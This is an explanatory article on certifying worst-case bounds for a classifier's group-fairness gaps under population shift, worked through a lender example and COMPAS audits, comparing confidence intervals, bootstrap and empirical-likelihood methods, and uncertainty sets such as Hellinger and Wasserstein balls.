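# Certifying a classifier's group fairness when the population may change: how to compute and judge worst-case bounds on disparity

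## What a fairness certificate promises

A fairness certificate is a proven upper bound on how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, and it holds for a whole set of populations. A classifier here is a trained model that gives each person a yes or no decision, such as granting or refusing a loan. Auditors usually measure the difference between groups on records from a single population. The classifier is then used on other people, a year later or in another region, where the measured difference may not hold. The certificate's bound also covers those other populations, provided they are within a stated distance of the one the auditor measured.

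The definitions of disparity come from research on algorithmic fairness, and the mathematics comes mostly from robust optimization, which studies decisions that must work even in the worst case.

### Populations and gaps

Each person is described by features, a group and a label. The features are the information the classifier may use, such as income and existing debts. The group is a category like sex or race. The label is the true outcome the classifier tries to predict. For a lender, it is positive if the person would repay. The lender never learns this about people it refuses, which causes problems later. A population is a joint distribution of features, group and label, which specifies how common each combination of the three is.

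The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. The true positive rate is the share accepted among those people, and the false positive rate is the share accepted among everyone else in the group. Disparity is the difference between two groups in a stated rate, and three versions of it recur in this literature:

- The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people accepted.
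- The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates.
- The equalized odds gap is the larger of two differences, the one in true positive rates and the one in false positive rates.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their loan example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. They thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. But demographic parity needs no true labels, which is a real advantage for an auditor. All three gaps depend only on decision, group and label, so they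 can be measured without inspecting the model's internals.

### The lender's records

One example runs through everything that follows. A lender has 10,000 audit records and a classifier that it does not intend to change.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share accepted | 0.50 | 0.42 |

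In group A, the classifier accepts 3,200 of the 4,000 people who would repay and 800 of the 4,000 who would not. In group B, it accepts 600 of the 800 who would repay and 240 of the 1,200 who would not. The acceptance rates are therefore 0.50 and 0.42, which gives a demographic parity gap of 0.08. The limit is 0.12, so the lender passes by a margin of 0.04.

The true positive rates differ by 0.05 and the false positive rates are equal, so the equal opportunity gap and the equalized odds gap are both 0.05. Papers define these gaps differently and can report different numbers for the same classifier. For equalized odds, *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) takes the larger of the two differences, as here, while *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) averages them, which would give 0.025. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness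 across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines equal opportunity through false positive rates, which would give a gap of zero. Bounds from different papers can be compared only after checking that the papers define the gap in the same way.

Now let the population change a little. The share accepted in a group follows from its base rate $b$ and its two error-related rates, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write it:

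$$\text{share accepted} = b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that a year later the base rate in group A has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 and the one in group B has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35. Nothing else is different: people who would repay look just as they did before, and so do people who would not. The two rates in each group therefore stay put, and the shares accepted become

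- group A: 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.53
- group B: 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.3925

The gap is now 0.1375, which exceeds the limit, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The equalized odds gap is still exactly 0.05, because it compares people with the same true label and does not depend on how many of them there are. Whether a shift causes a violation therefore depends on which gap the lender is required to limit.

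### Three ways for a measured gap to mislead

The 0.08 in the lender's file could be a poor guide for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The sample may be too small. Group B has only 800 people who would repay, and another draw of 800 would give a somewhat different true positive rate. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model per dataset, then repeatedly drew 1,000 records and recomputed the gap each time. The gap varied a great deal even though the model and population stayed the same. Collecting more records reduces this variation.

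The population may have changed, as in the calculation above. Distribution shift is any difference between the original population, which the audit data came from, and the population the classifier is used on. Collecting more records from the original population does not reduce this difference.

Finally, the data may misrepresent even the population it came from. Mandal and colleagues mention biased samples and missing or noisy attributes. Many certificates are valid only if the data has no such faults. Ehyaei and colleagues, for instance, assume that every recorded label and group is correct.

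Certificates mainly address changes in the population, and there is good evidence that this is a practical concern. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on surgery records from 2013 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models through 2023 without updating them. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three models, but the gap in calibration (how well predicted risks match observed rates) narrowed for the death and pneumonia models.

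Some population shifts affect a classifier's disparity much more than others. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used US census data to study classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Moving such a classifier from one state to another changed its demographic parity gap unpredictably, and a classifier that met the criterion in its original state could fail it elsewhere. But the gap hardly changed when a classifier trained on nationwide data from 2014 was tested on each year up to 2018. An auditor who has only the original records cannot tell which kind of shift to expect, which is why a worst-case bound is appealing.

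### The certificate as a formula

In symbols, a certificate is the statement

$$\sup_{Q \in U} |F(Q)| \le \varepsilon$$

$Q$ is a population on which the classifier might be used. $U$ is the uncertainty set (some papers call it an ambiguity set), the stated collection of populations that the certificate covers. $F(Q)$ is the disparity of the fixed classifier on $Q$, here the share accepted in group A minus the share accepted in group B. The bars denote absolute value, which is needed because a shift could reverse which group has the advantage. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of these absolute values exceeds; in practice, it can be read as the maximum. $\varepsilon$ is the bound given in the certificate.

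Usually $U$ consists of all populations within some distance, called the radius, of the original population $P$. At radius zero the set contains only $P$, so the worst case is the disparity of 0.08 that the lender measured. A larger radius adds populations and removes none, so the worst case can only stay the same or go up. The lender wants $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.12 for a radius that covers the changes it seriously expects.

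Such a guarantee bounds the gap by $\varepsilon$ if the population in use belongs to $U$. It gives no bound for populations outside $U$, and it doesn't say how likely the population in use is to belong to $U$. The bound must hold for every population in $U$, not just on average, so a single population with a gap above $\varepsilon$ rules out the certificate, however implausible that population is compared with the others.

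A large $\varepsilon$ is harder to interpret, because the supremum is often difficult to compute exactly. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022), for example, first defines the exact worst case and then looks for a computable upper bound on it. So an $\varepsilon$ of 0.20 could mean that $U$ contains a population with a gap of 0.20, or that the true worst case is 0.11 and the method overestimated it. If the overestimate is large enough, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing of interest.

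### Why the set needs a limit

If $U$ is unrestricted, the guarantee must hold for every possible population. This is impossible for any non-constant classifier, meaning one that accepts some kinds of people and rejects others.

Suppose a classifier accepts one kind of person and rejects another. If the two kinds belong to different groups, then in a population of only these two kinds, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the gap is 1. If both kinds belong to the same group, say A, consider any kind of person in group B. The classifier either accepts or rejects that kind. If group B consists only of that kind, and group A only of the kind that gets the opposite decision, the gap is again 1. An unrestricted certificate would therefore be 1 for both an excellent classifier and a terrible one.

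The lender's file already contains 4,000 accepted members of group A and 1,160 rejected members of group B. A population made up only of people like those 5,160 would have a gap of 1, so the gap can reach 1 without any new kinds of people.

The lender would want to exclude that population because it is absurd, but an absurd population is not always easy to recognise. Mandal and colleagues started with a classifier whose demographic parity gap was at most 0.02 on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published. When they gave some records more weight and others less, the gap rose to at least 0.2, although the distribution of each single feature stayed almost the same. Comparing features one at a time, as a hurried check of new data tends to do, would have missed the change. An uncertainty set therefore needs a precise definition of distance or of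 permitted change, and much of what follows depends on which definition is chosen.

### Where the idea came from

Planning against a set of possible distributions is older than machine learning. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and planned for the worst value in a set. From 2013 on, researchers defined the set as a neighbourhood of adjustable radius around the observed data, and fairness researchers adopted that construction.

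By 2019, Schumann and colleagues had bounded disparity in a new population, but their bound requires samples from that population. Two papers from 2022 gave bounds that don't require such samples. One of them, by Chen and colleagues, bounds the disparity of any given classifier over all populations within a stated distance of the original, with a separate limit on the distance for each group.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the classifier's prediction loss, a measure of its errors, rather than its disparity. It also considers only nearby populations in which all groups have the same base rate. This set would exclude the lender's own population, whose base rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and if the radius were too small, the set would be empty and there would be no certificate. The paper justifies the restriction on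 the grounds that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold perfectly when base rates are equal, so the loss there shows how far the model is from an attainable ideal. That loss does not tell the lender whether its gap will stay under 0.12.

Each of the two 2022 papers contains a claim to be first. Both claims are defensible with their qualifiers attached, and not without them.

### Certifying is not training

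Robust optimization normally looks for a good decision. For classifiers the standard problem is

$$\min_{h} \; \sup_{Q \in U} \; L(h, Q)$$

where $h$ ranges over the classifiers one could build and $L(h,Q)$ is the expected loss of $h$ on population $Q$. The inner part asks how badly a given classifier can do. The outer part searches for the classifier whose worst case is mildest. Certifying means answering the inner question, with disparity in place of loss, for one classifier that stays as it is. Training for robust fairness means doing both.

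Mandal and colleagues train a classifier to stay fair when the population changes, rather than certifying an existing one. A learner repeatedly proposes a classifier, and an adversary finds the reweighting of the data that makes it look most unfair. The adversary is in effect solving a small certification problem, which is one reason the two literatures share so many techniques. In their experiments, classifiers that stayed fair over more populations were less accurate. Certifying leaves the classifier unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't fix any unfairness either. A lender that gets a worst-case bound of 0.20 learns only that there may be a problem.

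The Shifty algorithms in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022) are also training methods. They produce models with high-confidence fairness guarantees for a changed mix of people, without using data from the new setting. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes how to train a classifier so that its overall acceptance rate stays steady whatever the shares of the groups.

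A model with such a guarantee may still need a certificate, because the training guarantee covers only the shifts its designers considered. For demographic parity, Taturyan and colleagues let the groups' shares of the population vary but hold the distribution within each group fixed. Such a shift would not change the lender's gap. With 5,000 people in each group, the classifier would still accept 50% of one and 42% of the other. The gap rose to 0.1375 because of a shift within the groups.

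## Measuring the disparity on the original data

The lender's gap of 0.08 is an estimate from 10,000 people, and an ordinary fairness test puts an interval around it to allow for sampling error. The test assumes that the population will stay the same, so its guarantee is much weaker than a certificate's. But a certificate starts from the same estimate, so it is subject to the same sampling error. If the uncertainty set includes the original population, a lender that can't show its gap is below the limit for that population can't show it for the whole set either.

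### The interval for the lender

For samples of this size a textbook formula is good enough. Write $a$ for the share accepted in a group and $n$ for its number of records. The standard error of the demographic parity gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a_A(1-a_A)}{n_A} + \frac{a_B(1-a_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{8000} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{2000}} \approx 0.0124$$

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.056 to 0.104. If the lender drew new samples again and again, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap. The upper end is below the limit of 0.12, so the lender still passes once sampling error counts against it.

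With 1,000 records in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.157, so the true gap could be almost zero or well over the limit.

Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which accounts for four fifths of the variance despite having a fifth of the records. Adding 8,000 members of group A would cut the margin of error from 0.024 to 0.023, while adding 2,000 members of group B would cut it to 0.019. A lender that can collect only 1,000 records should therefore take 500 from each group, which gives a margin of 0.062, compared with 0.077 if it kept the current four-to-one split.

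Gaps that depend on the true label are estimated from fewer records. The equal opportunity gap of 0.05 is computed from only the 4,000 people in group A and the 800 in group B who would repay, and its interval is 0.018 to 0.082.

### How much the gap moves between samples

Ehyaei and colleagues tested a fixed classifier on repeated draws of 1,000 records, using eight datasets that included census income records, a medical expenditure survey and HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit. In a second version of the experiment, they trained a new classifier on every draw. Each version used 10,000 draws. They computed gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, which varied widely between draws on datasets such as HELOC.

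Only the version with a fixed classifier is relevant to certificates, because when the classifier changes along with the records, a wide band may just mean that training is unstable.

Even for the fixed classifier, the formula above predicts a wide band of measured gaps. The experiment's settings call for balanced samples, so 1,000 records contain 500 people from each group. With acceptance rates near one half, the standard error is about 0.032, and 95% of the measured gaps should fall within about 0.06 of the true one. The lender's margin between its measured gap and its limit is only 0.04, so 1,000 records are too few for it. Ehyaei and colleagues treat the fragility as a reason to audit the worst case over nearby populations, but a confidence interval is a simpler way to account for sampling error alone.

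### Many subgroups at once

A small gap between two groups can hide larger gaps within them. The lender might accept a reasonable share of group B overall and still turn away its youngest members far too often. But if we check every combination of race, sex and age, with 58 subgroups and a separate 95% interval for each, about three intervals would miss the true value by chance.

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. They need only an audit trail, meaning held-out records with group, true label and the classifier's decision, and no access to the model itself. They compare each subgroup $G$ with a target $\theta$:

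$$\epsilon(G) = E[L \mid G] - \theta$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the auditor wants to average, for instance 1 for an accepted person and 0 for a rejected one. Group B's disparity is −0.064 if the target is the lender's overall acceptance rate of 0.484, and −0.08 if the target is group A's rate. The second figure is the familiar gap between the two groups' rates, with a minus sign.

The auditor computes the bounds with the bootstrap, which treats the audit records as if they were the population. The auditor draws 10,000 records with replacement from the original 10,000, recomputes every subgroup's disparity, and records the largest deviation from the original estimates. After repeating this several hundred times, the auditor could use the 95th percentile of those largest deviations as the margin of error for every subgroup.

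This method works poorly when some subgroups are small. The acceptance rate in a subgroup of five people can jump from 20% to 60% in a single redraw. The largest deviation will therefore usually come from a tiny subgroup, and every other subgroup then gets the same wide margin. The bootstrap also can't estimate the percentile reliably when the collection includes very small subgroups.

Cherian and Candès first multiply each deviation by the square of the subgroup's share of the records, and divide by it again at the end. This makes the bounds valid but overcorrects. The lender's groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so group B's margin would be 16 times group A's, when the numbers of people justify a factor of about two. Their recommended version adds a scaling factor:

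$$\text{margin}(G) = t^* \cdot \frac{\hat{s}(G)}{P_n(G)^2}$$

$P_n(G)$ is the subgroup's share of the records. The factor $\hat{s}(G)$ is roughly that share to the power 3/2, times a standard deviation, and $t^*$ is the bootstrap percentile of the largest scaled deviation. The powers cancel so that the margin shrinks with the square root of the subgroup's size, as in the textbook interval. Below a floor, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the records, the factor stops adjusting to the subgroup's share, and margins again grow quickly as subgroups get smaller. This scaling makes the margins for the largest subgroups somewhat wider than before.

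The guarantee is for large samples. In one simulation, bounds with a nominal confidence of 90% all held simultaneously in 81% of trials with 200 records and in 88% of trials with 1,600.

The same tools can bound the equalized odds gap. The auditor bounds the gaps in true positive and false positive rates separately, allows each bound half the error probability, and takes the larger bound. Using textbook intervals this way, the lender can say with 95% confidence that its equalized odds gap is at most 0.087.

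### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. A high-risk rating counts as a "positive" decision, so a false positive is a defendant rated high-risk who did not reoffend. Earlier work found many more false positives among African-American than among Caucasian defendants. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, replied that the groups should be compared on positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.

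Cherian and Candès checked Northpointe's reply and found, with 90% confidence, that the positive predictive value is at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, so Northpointe was right that it isn't lower. They then computed simultaneous intervals for 58 subgroups by race, sex and age. These supported parity for several African-American subgroups but not all, and younger men tended to have higher predictive values than Caucasian defendants as a whole. Each audit took under a second on a laptop.

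They also looked for evidence of harm, flagging a subgroup only when the data showed that its disparity exceeded a tolerance. The procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, here to 10%. Certification is stricter, because the probability of even one false certificate must stay small. Cherian and Candès consider a false flag the less serious mistake, which seems right, since a flag leads to further checks, whereas a certificate tends to end them.

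In the preprint of the same paper, Cherian and Candès (2023) flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. Among African-American defendants, the excess false positives were concentrated in the younger ones. An audit by race alone would have missed how much age mattered. Northpointe's tool also showed disparities by the company's preferred measure, positive predictive value, which was at least 5 points below average for women, women under 25, and Caucasian women under 25.

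### Intervals from empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a different calculation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's true gap could be 0.12. Empirical likelihood gives every record a weight and looks for the most even weights under which the weighted records show a gap of exactly 0.12. If only very uneven weights will do it, then 0.12 is implausible. In symbols,

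$$\ell(\epsilon) = -2 \max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(n\,p_i)$$

where the maximum is over weights $p_i$ that add up to one and produce the disparity $\epsilon$. Equal weights give $\ell = 0$. At the true disparity, $\ell$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group, so for a single group the 95% interval contains every $\epsilon$ with $\ell$ below 3.84. A second version, the Euclidean one, measures unevenness by squared distance from equal weights. Its solution is an explicit formula, so the computer doesn't have to search for it.

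Tang and colleagues compared both versions with the bootstrap on simulated data with 2, 5 or 10 groups, repeating each simulation 2,000 times. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the bounds contained the true value, and it should be 0.95.

| Method | Coverage, 2,000 to 8,000 records | Minutes, 10 groups and 4,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap without rescaling | 0.89 to 0.93 | 50.4 |
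| Empirical likelihood | 0.94 to 0.95 | 28.3 |
| Euclidean version | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.04 |

Only the Euclidean version of empirical likelihood saves the several orders of magnitude in computing time claimed in the abstract. Plain empirical likelihood took about half as long as the bootstrap in the case shown, but longer with 10 groups and 400 records. The times seem to cover all 2,000 repetitions, so one bootstrap audit would take about a second and a half. Cherian and Candès needed under seven seconds for 1,275 subgroups. These times are short enough that speed shouldn't decide which method is used to audit a lender.

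Better coverage would be a good reason, but the comparison doesn't clearly show it. The comparison uses the bootstrap without the rescaling that Cherian and Candès recommend. With two groups, the bootstrap's coverage also stays near 0.90 regardless of the number of records, although Cherian and Candès proved that it converges to the stated level. The comparison may have used a cutoff meant for a one-sided bound at both ends of an interval, which would give coverage of about 0.90, but this is only a guess.

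For the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the difference in positive predictive value between African-American and Caucasian defendants, based on 2,174 people. This interval is too narrow, because its margin is 0.020 and the textbook margin for two groups of that total size is at least 0.038 if both predictive values are between 0.3 and 0.7. With a margin of 0.038, the interval would begin at about zero. The likely cause of the narrow interval is that the method estimates the Caucasian rate from the data and then treats it as known exactly. The paper contains a theorem that the same cutoff remains valid for an estimated target, but this arithmetic suggests otherwise.

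The lender could make the same mistake by treating group B's acceptance rate of 0.42 as a fixed benchmark. Its interval would then run from 0.069 to 0.091 and be less than half as wide as it should be. Readers of an audit report should check that the interval accounts for the error in both groups.

### Two meanings of "certify"

In both COMPAS analyses, positive predictive value is higher for African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès treat this result as certifying Northpointe's claim that the value is not lower for this group, whereas Tang and colleagues treat it as evidence of a disparity because the interval excludes zero.

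The papers disagree because they require different things for a certificate. Tang and colleagues test the hypothesis that every disparity is exactly zero, and issue a "certificate of fairness" if the data do not contradict it. But data can also fail to contradict a false hypothesis when there are too few records. The table below compares the lender's results under this rule and under one that requires the whole interval to lie within the limit. The measured gap is 0.08 in every row.

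| Records | 95% interval for the gap | Contains zero | Upper end below 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.028 to 0.188 | Yes: certificate | No: no certificate |
| 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.157 | No: no certificate | No: no certificate |
| 10,000 | 0.056 to 0.104 | No: no certificate | Yes: certificate |

Under the first rule, the lender gets its certificate with 500 records, or any number below about 920, but loses it by collecting more. A lender that wanted to pass would therefore keep its audit small, while one with an enormous number of records would fail over a gap of 0.001, which is too small to matter.

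This rule protects the lender by limiting the chance of failing a perfectly fair model to about 5%. But it does not limit the chance of passing an unfair model, which is the error that matters to the applicants and to anyone relying on the certificate.

Requiring the upper end to lie below the limit shifts the burden of proof to the lender, who gets a certificate only by refuting the starting hypothesis that the gap is too large. (The lower end must also lie above −0.12, in case the classifier favours group B.) With a measured gap of 0.08, passing takes about 3,700 records. If the true gap is also 0.08, a lender with that many records would pass about half the time, because half of all samples would show a larger gap. With 10,000 records, it would pass about 90% of the time.

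The certificates of Cherian and Candès work in this direction, and in their simulations small samples led to few certificates, as they should. In one simulation, 14.5% of the subgroups that deserved a certificate got one with 100 records, and 70.9% did with 1,600. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that a subgroup is treated unfairly.

Empirical likelihood does not require the weaker rule. Tang and colleagues describe a test of the hypothesis that a disparity is at or above a chosen threshold. They use it for flagging, but rejecting that hypothesis provides the evidence a certificate needs. An auditor could use their method, account for the error in both groups, and test against 0.12 instead of zero.

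### What more records cannot settle

Suppose the lender collects a million records and measures 0.08 again. The interval narrows to [0.078, 0.082], but the change in base rates worked out earlier would still raise the gap to 0.1375.

Subgroup audits also give some information about population change, because all future applicants could come from a single subgroup. On this basis, Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to smoother reweightings of the records. They doubt that the worst case over a mathematically convenient set resembles most real shifts, and propose that auditors check particular shifts as they come up. This is a fair objection to worst-case certificates, but their approach requires someone to know which shift to check.

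Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in only one of the two groups. Sick and healthy patients in that group may look just as they did in 2019, in which case the model still satisfies equalized odds. Or the new cases may be milder and harder to detect, so that the true positive rate falls in that group alone. The 2019 records are identical in both cases, so the hospital cannot use any test on them to determine which case it is in.

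## Choosing which populations to cover

No one can tell from the hospital's 2019 records which kind of change is coming, so whoever issues a certificate has to state which changes it covers. A bound of 0.12 over moderate changes in base rates and a bound of 0.12 over small changes in income are different guarantees, because either can hold without the other.

*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) raises two questions about an ambiguity set: what information about the original population should it use, and how large should its radius be? The radius can't be chosen until we know what it measures, because 0.05 means something different for a base rate than for a distance between populations.

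### Limits on percentages

The easiest sets of populations to explain are those defined by limits on percentages. The auditor divides the population into categories, gives an interval for each category's share, and assumes that the makeup of each category stays the same. A lender opening city branches might state that city residents will make up 40% to 60% of the applicants in each group. The method in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* works this way and, according to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), accepts either exact shares for the new setting or intervals that contain them.

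For label shift, Chen and colleagues limit the change in each group's base rate:

$$|b'_g - b_g| \le B_g$$

Here $b_g$ is the base rate of group $g$ today, $b'_g$ is the new one, and $B_g$ is the limit for that group. With a limit of 0.05 in both groups, the lender's set includes, at its edge, the population with base rates of 0.55 and 0.35, where the gap was 0.1375. The set includes only populations in which people who would repay have the same distribution of features as before. If the hospital's new cases are milder than the old ones, no limit on base rates covers them.

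### Limits on reweighting

A weight of 1.1 on a kind of person makes that kind 10% more common. Unlimited weights can push the lender's gap to 1, so the set of populations must limit the weights in some way.

For covariate shift, where the weights depend only on features, Chen and colleagues cap the variance of the weights within each group. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) instead considers the worst subsample of a given size. If the subsample must contain 80% of the population, no weight can exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. The user also chooses what may shift and what must stay fixed. For example, the user could keep the mix of ages fixed and let incomes vary among people of the same age.

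### Hellinger distance

A ball contains every population within some distance of the original, without naming the part that changes. Kang and colleagues use the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\int \left(\sqrt{p(z)} - \sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2 dz}$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ measure how common people of kind $z$ are in the two populations. In words: take the square roots of the two frequencies, square their difference, add up over all kinds of people, halve the sum, and take the square root. The result is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no kind of person in common.

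Kang and colleagues' set contains only populations with equal base rates. For the lender, the nearest such population is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.028.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how much people would have to change to turn one population into the other. A plan $\pi$ pairs people in $P$ with people in $Q$, and $c(z,z')$ is the cost of turning $z$ into $z'$. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

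$$W_k(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} \left( E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\left[c(z,z')^k\right] \right)^{1/k}$$

With $k=1$, the radius limits the average change across people, so a radius of $1,000 allows everyone's income to change by $1,000, or 1% of people's incomes to change by $100,000 while the rest stay the same. As $k$ grows, large individual changes count for more, and with $k=\infty$ nobody's income may change by more than the radius.

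Suppose that half of all applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $40,000. Here are three possible new populations, with $k=1$ and the difference in income as the cost:

| New population | Hellinger distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half earn $20,000, half earn $41,000 | 0.71 | $500 |
| Half earn $20,000, half earn $400,000 | 0.71 | $180,000 |
| 90% earn $20,000, 10% earn $40,000 | 0.32 | $8,000 |

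Reweighting can produce only the last of these. The original population contains nobody who earns $41,000, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. A small Wasserstein ball does include the $41,000 population, because $41,000 is close to $40,000. The Hellinger distance doesn't depend on how close the incomes are, so a move from $40,000 to $41,000 counts the same as a move to $400,000.

In a population within a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1, up to about 2% of people can be unlike any in the data, however different they are. Kang and colleagues tested their more general certificate on such mixtures, adding people whose features did not occur in the original population. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far two populations differ, is infinite if the new population contains any such people.

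Ehyaei and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for their fairness audits because it accounts for how similar people are. They set the distance between people with different groups or labels to infinity because they considered the records of both trustworthy. As a result, every population in the ball has exactly the original share of each combination of group and label. No finite radius can therefore cover a population where group A's base rate is 0.55 rather than the lender's 0.50.

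The radius also limits movement across the whole population rather than within each group, so a small group can move further than a large one. Group B's repayers are 8% of the lender's population. If only they move, with $k=1$, they can move by 12.5 times the radius on average, whereas group A's repayers, at 40%, can move by only 2.5 times the radius. Setting separate limits for each group, as in Chen and colleagues' sets, avoids this.

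A ball can also contain people who could not exist. If the cost treats age and work history as separate numbers, a modest change can produce a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment. The 2025 paper on ambiguity sets describes a series of narrower sets that exclude such cases. One keeps the order in which features arise, a narrower one keeps the graph of causes and effects, and the narrowest also keeps the equations that link causes to effects. In the narrowest set, only the part of each feature that its causes don't explain may change. Using that set requires knowing or estimating the equations, and the method assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once.

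### One change, several measurements

The table below gives measurements for two changes to the lender's population. In one, the base rates move to 0.55 and 0.35. In the other, the two groups become equal in size but are otherwise unchanged.

| | Base rates 0.55 and 0.35 | Groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap afterwards | 0.1375 | 0.08 |
| Largest change in a base rate | 0.05 | 0 |
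| Variance of weights within each group | 0.01 | 0 |
| Largest weight | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.036 | 0.23 |
| Wasserstein distance, group and label fixed | infinite | infinite |

The harmless change is more than six times as large in Hellinger distance as the change that breaks the limit. A Hellinger certificate with a radius of 0.1 would not cover the population with equal groups, even though its gap is the same as today's. Measuring change within each group therefore makes more sense.

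The table also shows that a raw distance is a poor guide to how much the gap can change. A Hellinger distance of only 0.036, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to raise the gap from 0.08 to 0.1375.

### Which gaps can move

Some sets cannot move some gaps at all.

| Uncertainty set | What may change | What stays fixed | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
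| Intervals on the shares of the two groups | Group sizes | Everything inside each group | Fixed | Fixed |
| Intervals on the shares of other categories | The mix of categories inside groups | Everything inside each category | Can move | Can move |
| Limits on base rates (label shift) | Base rates | Features, given label and group | Can move | Fixed |
| Limits on reweighting by features (covariate shift) | The mix of features in each group | Chance of a positive label, given features and group | Can move | Can move |
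| Limits on reweighting whole records | How common each kind of person is | Which kinds of people exist | Can move | Can move |
| Hellinger ball | Anything, within the radius | Nothing | Can move | Can move |
| Wasserstein ball, group and label fixed | Features | The share of each group and label combination | Can move | Can move |

A certificate is correct but worthless if the gap is the same for every population in the set. For example, a lender could "certify" its equalized odds gap of 0.05 against every possible change in base rates, but this would add nothing to the original measurement except the assumption of label shift.

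Positive predictive value, which was at issue in the COMPAS dispute, does change under label shift. The difference between the lender's groups, calculated with Asiaee and Aryan's formula, grows from 0.086 to 0.161 when the base rates change to 0.55 and 0.35.

Label shift leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged only if the changes in the two groups' acceptance rates cancel, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem states. For the lender, this means the base rate must rise by 0.055 in group A for every 0.06 in group B. Asiaee and Aryan also remark that demographic parity is safe if both base rates change by the same factor, but this is not true in general. Raising both of the lender's base rates by 10% increases the gap from 0.08 to 0.088.

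### Causal graphs

A set can also limit what can change instead of how much. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a context variable for the site where the data come from and draw an arrow from it to each variable that may behave differently from site to site.

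In their example, a classifier predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus, and body temperature. Sites differ in their mix of ages and in how well they measure temperature, so the context variable has arrows to age group and temperature but not to exposure or flu. People of the same age group and exposure therefore have the same chance of flu at every site.

A graph like this can make a radius unnecessary. Take a classifier that uses only age group and exposure, and compare its error rates between adults and children. A different mix of ages changes only the sizes of the two groups, and a bad thermometer doesn't matter to a classifier that ignores temperature. Its equalized odds gap is the same at every site, however much the sites differ. (It may still be a large gap. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that leaving out temperature kept accuracy steady but made the equalized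 odds violations worse, until they added a fairness constraint in training.)

For a classifier that uses temperature, the graph doesn't limit how bad the thermometers may be, so the auditor has to add a limit. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) combines the two ideas, though for prediction loss rather than disparity. The user names the mechanism that may change, describes the change with a few parameters, and looks for the worst case over a range of their values.

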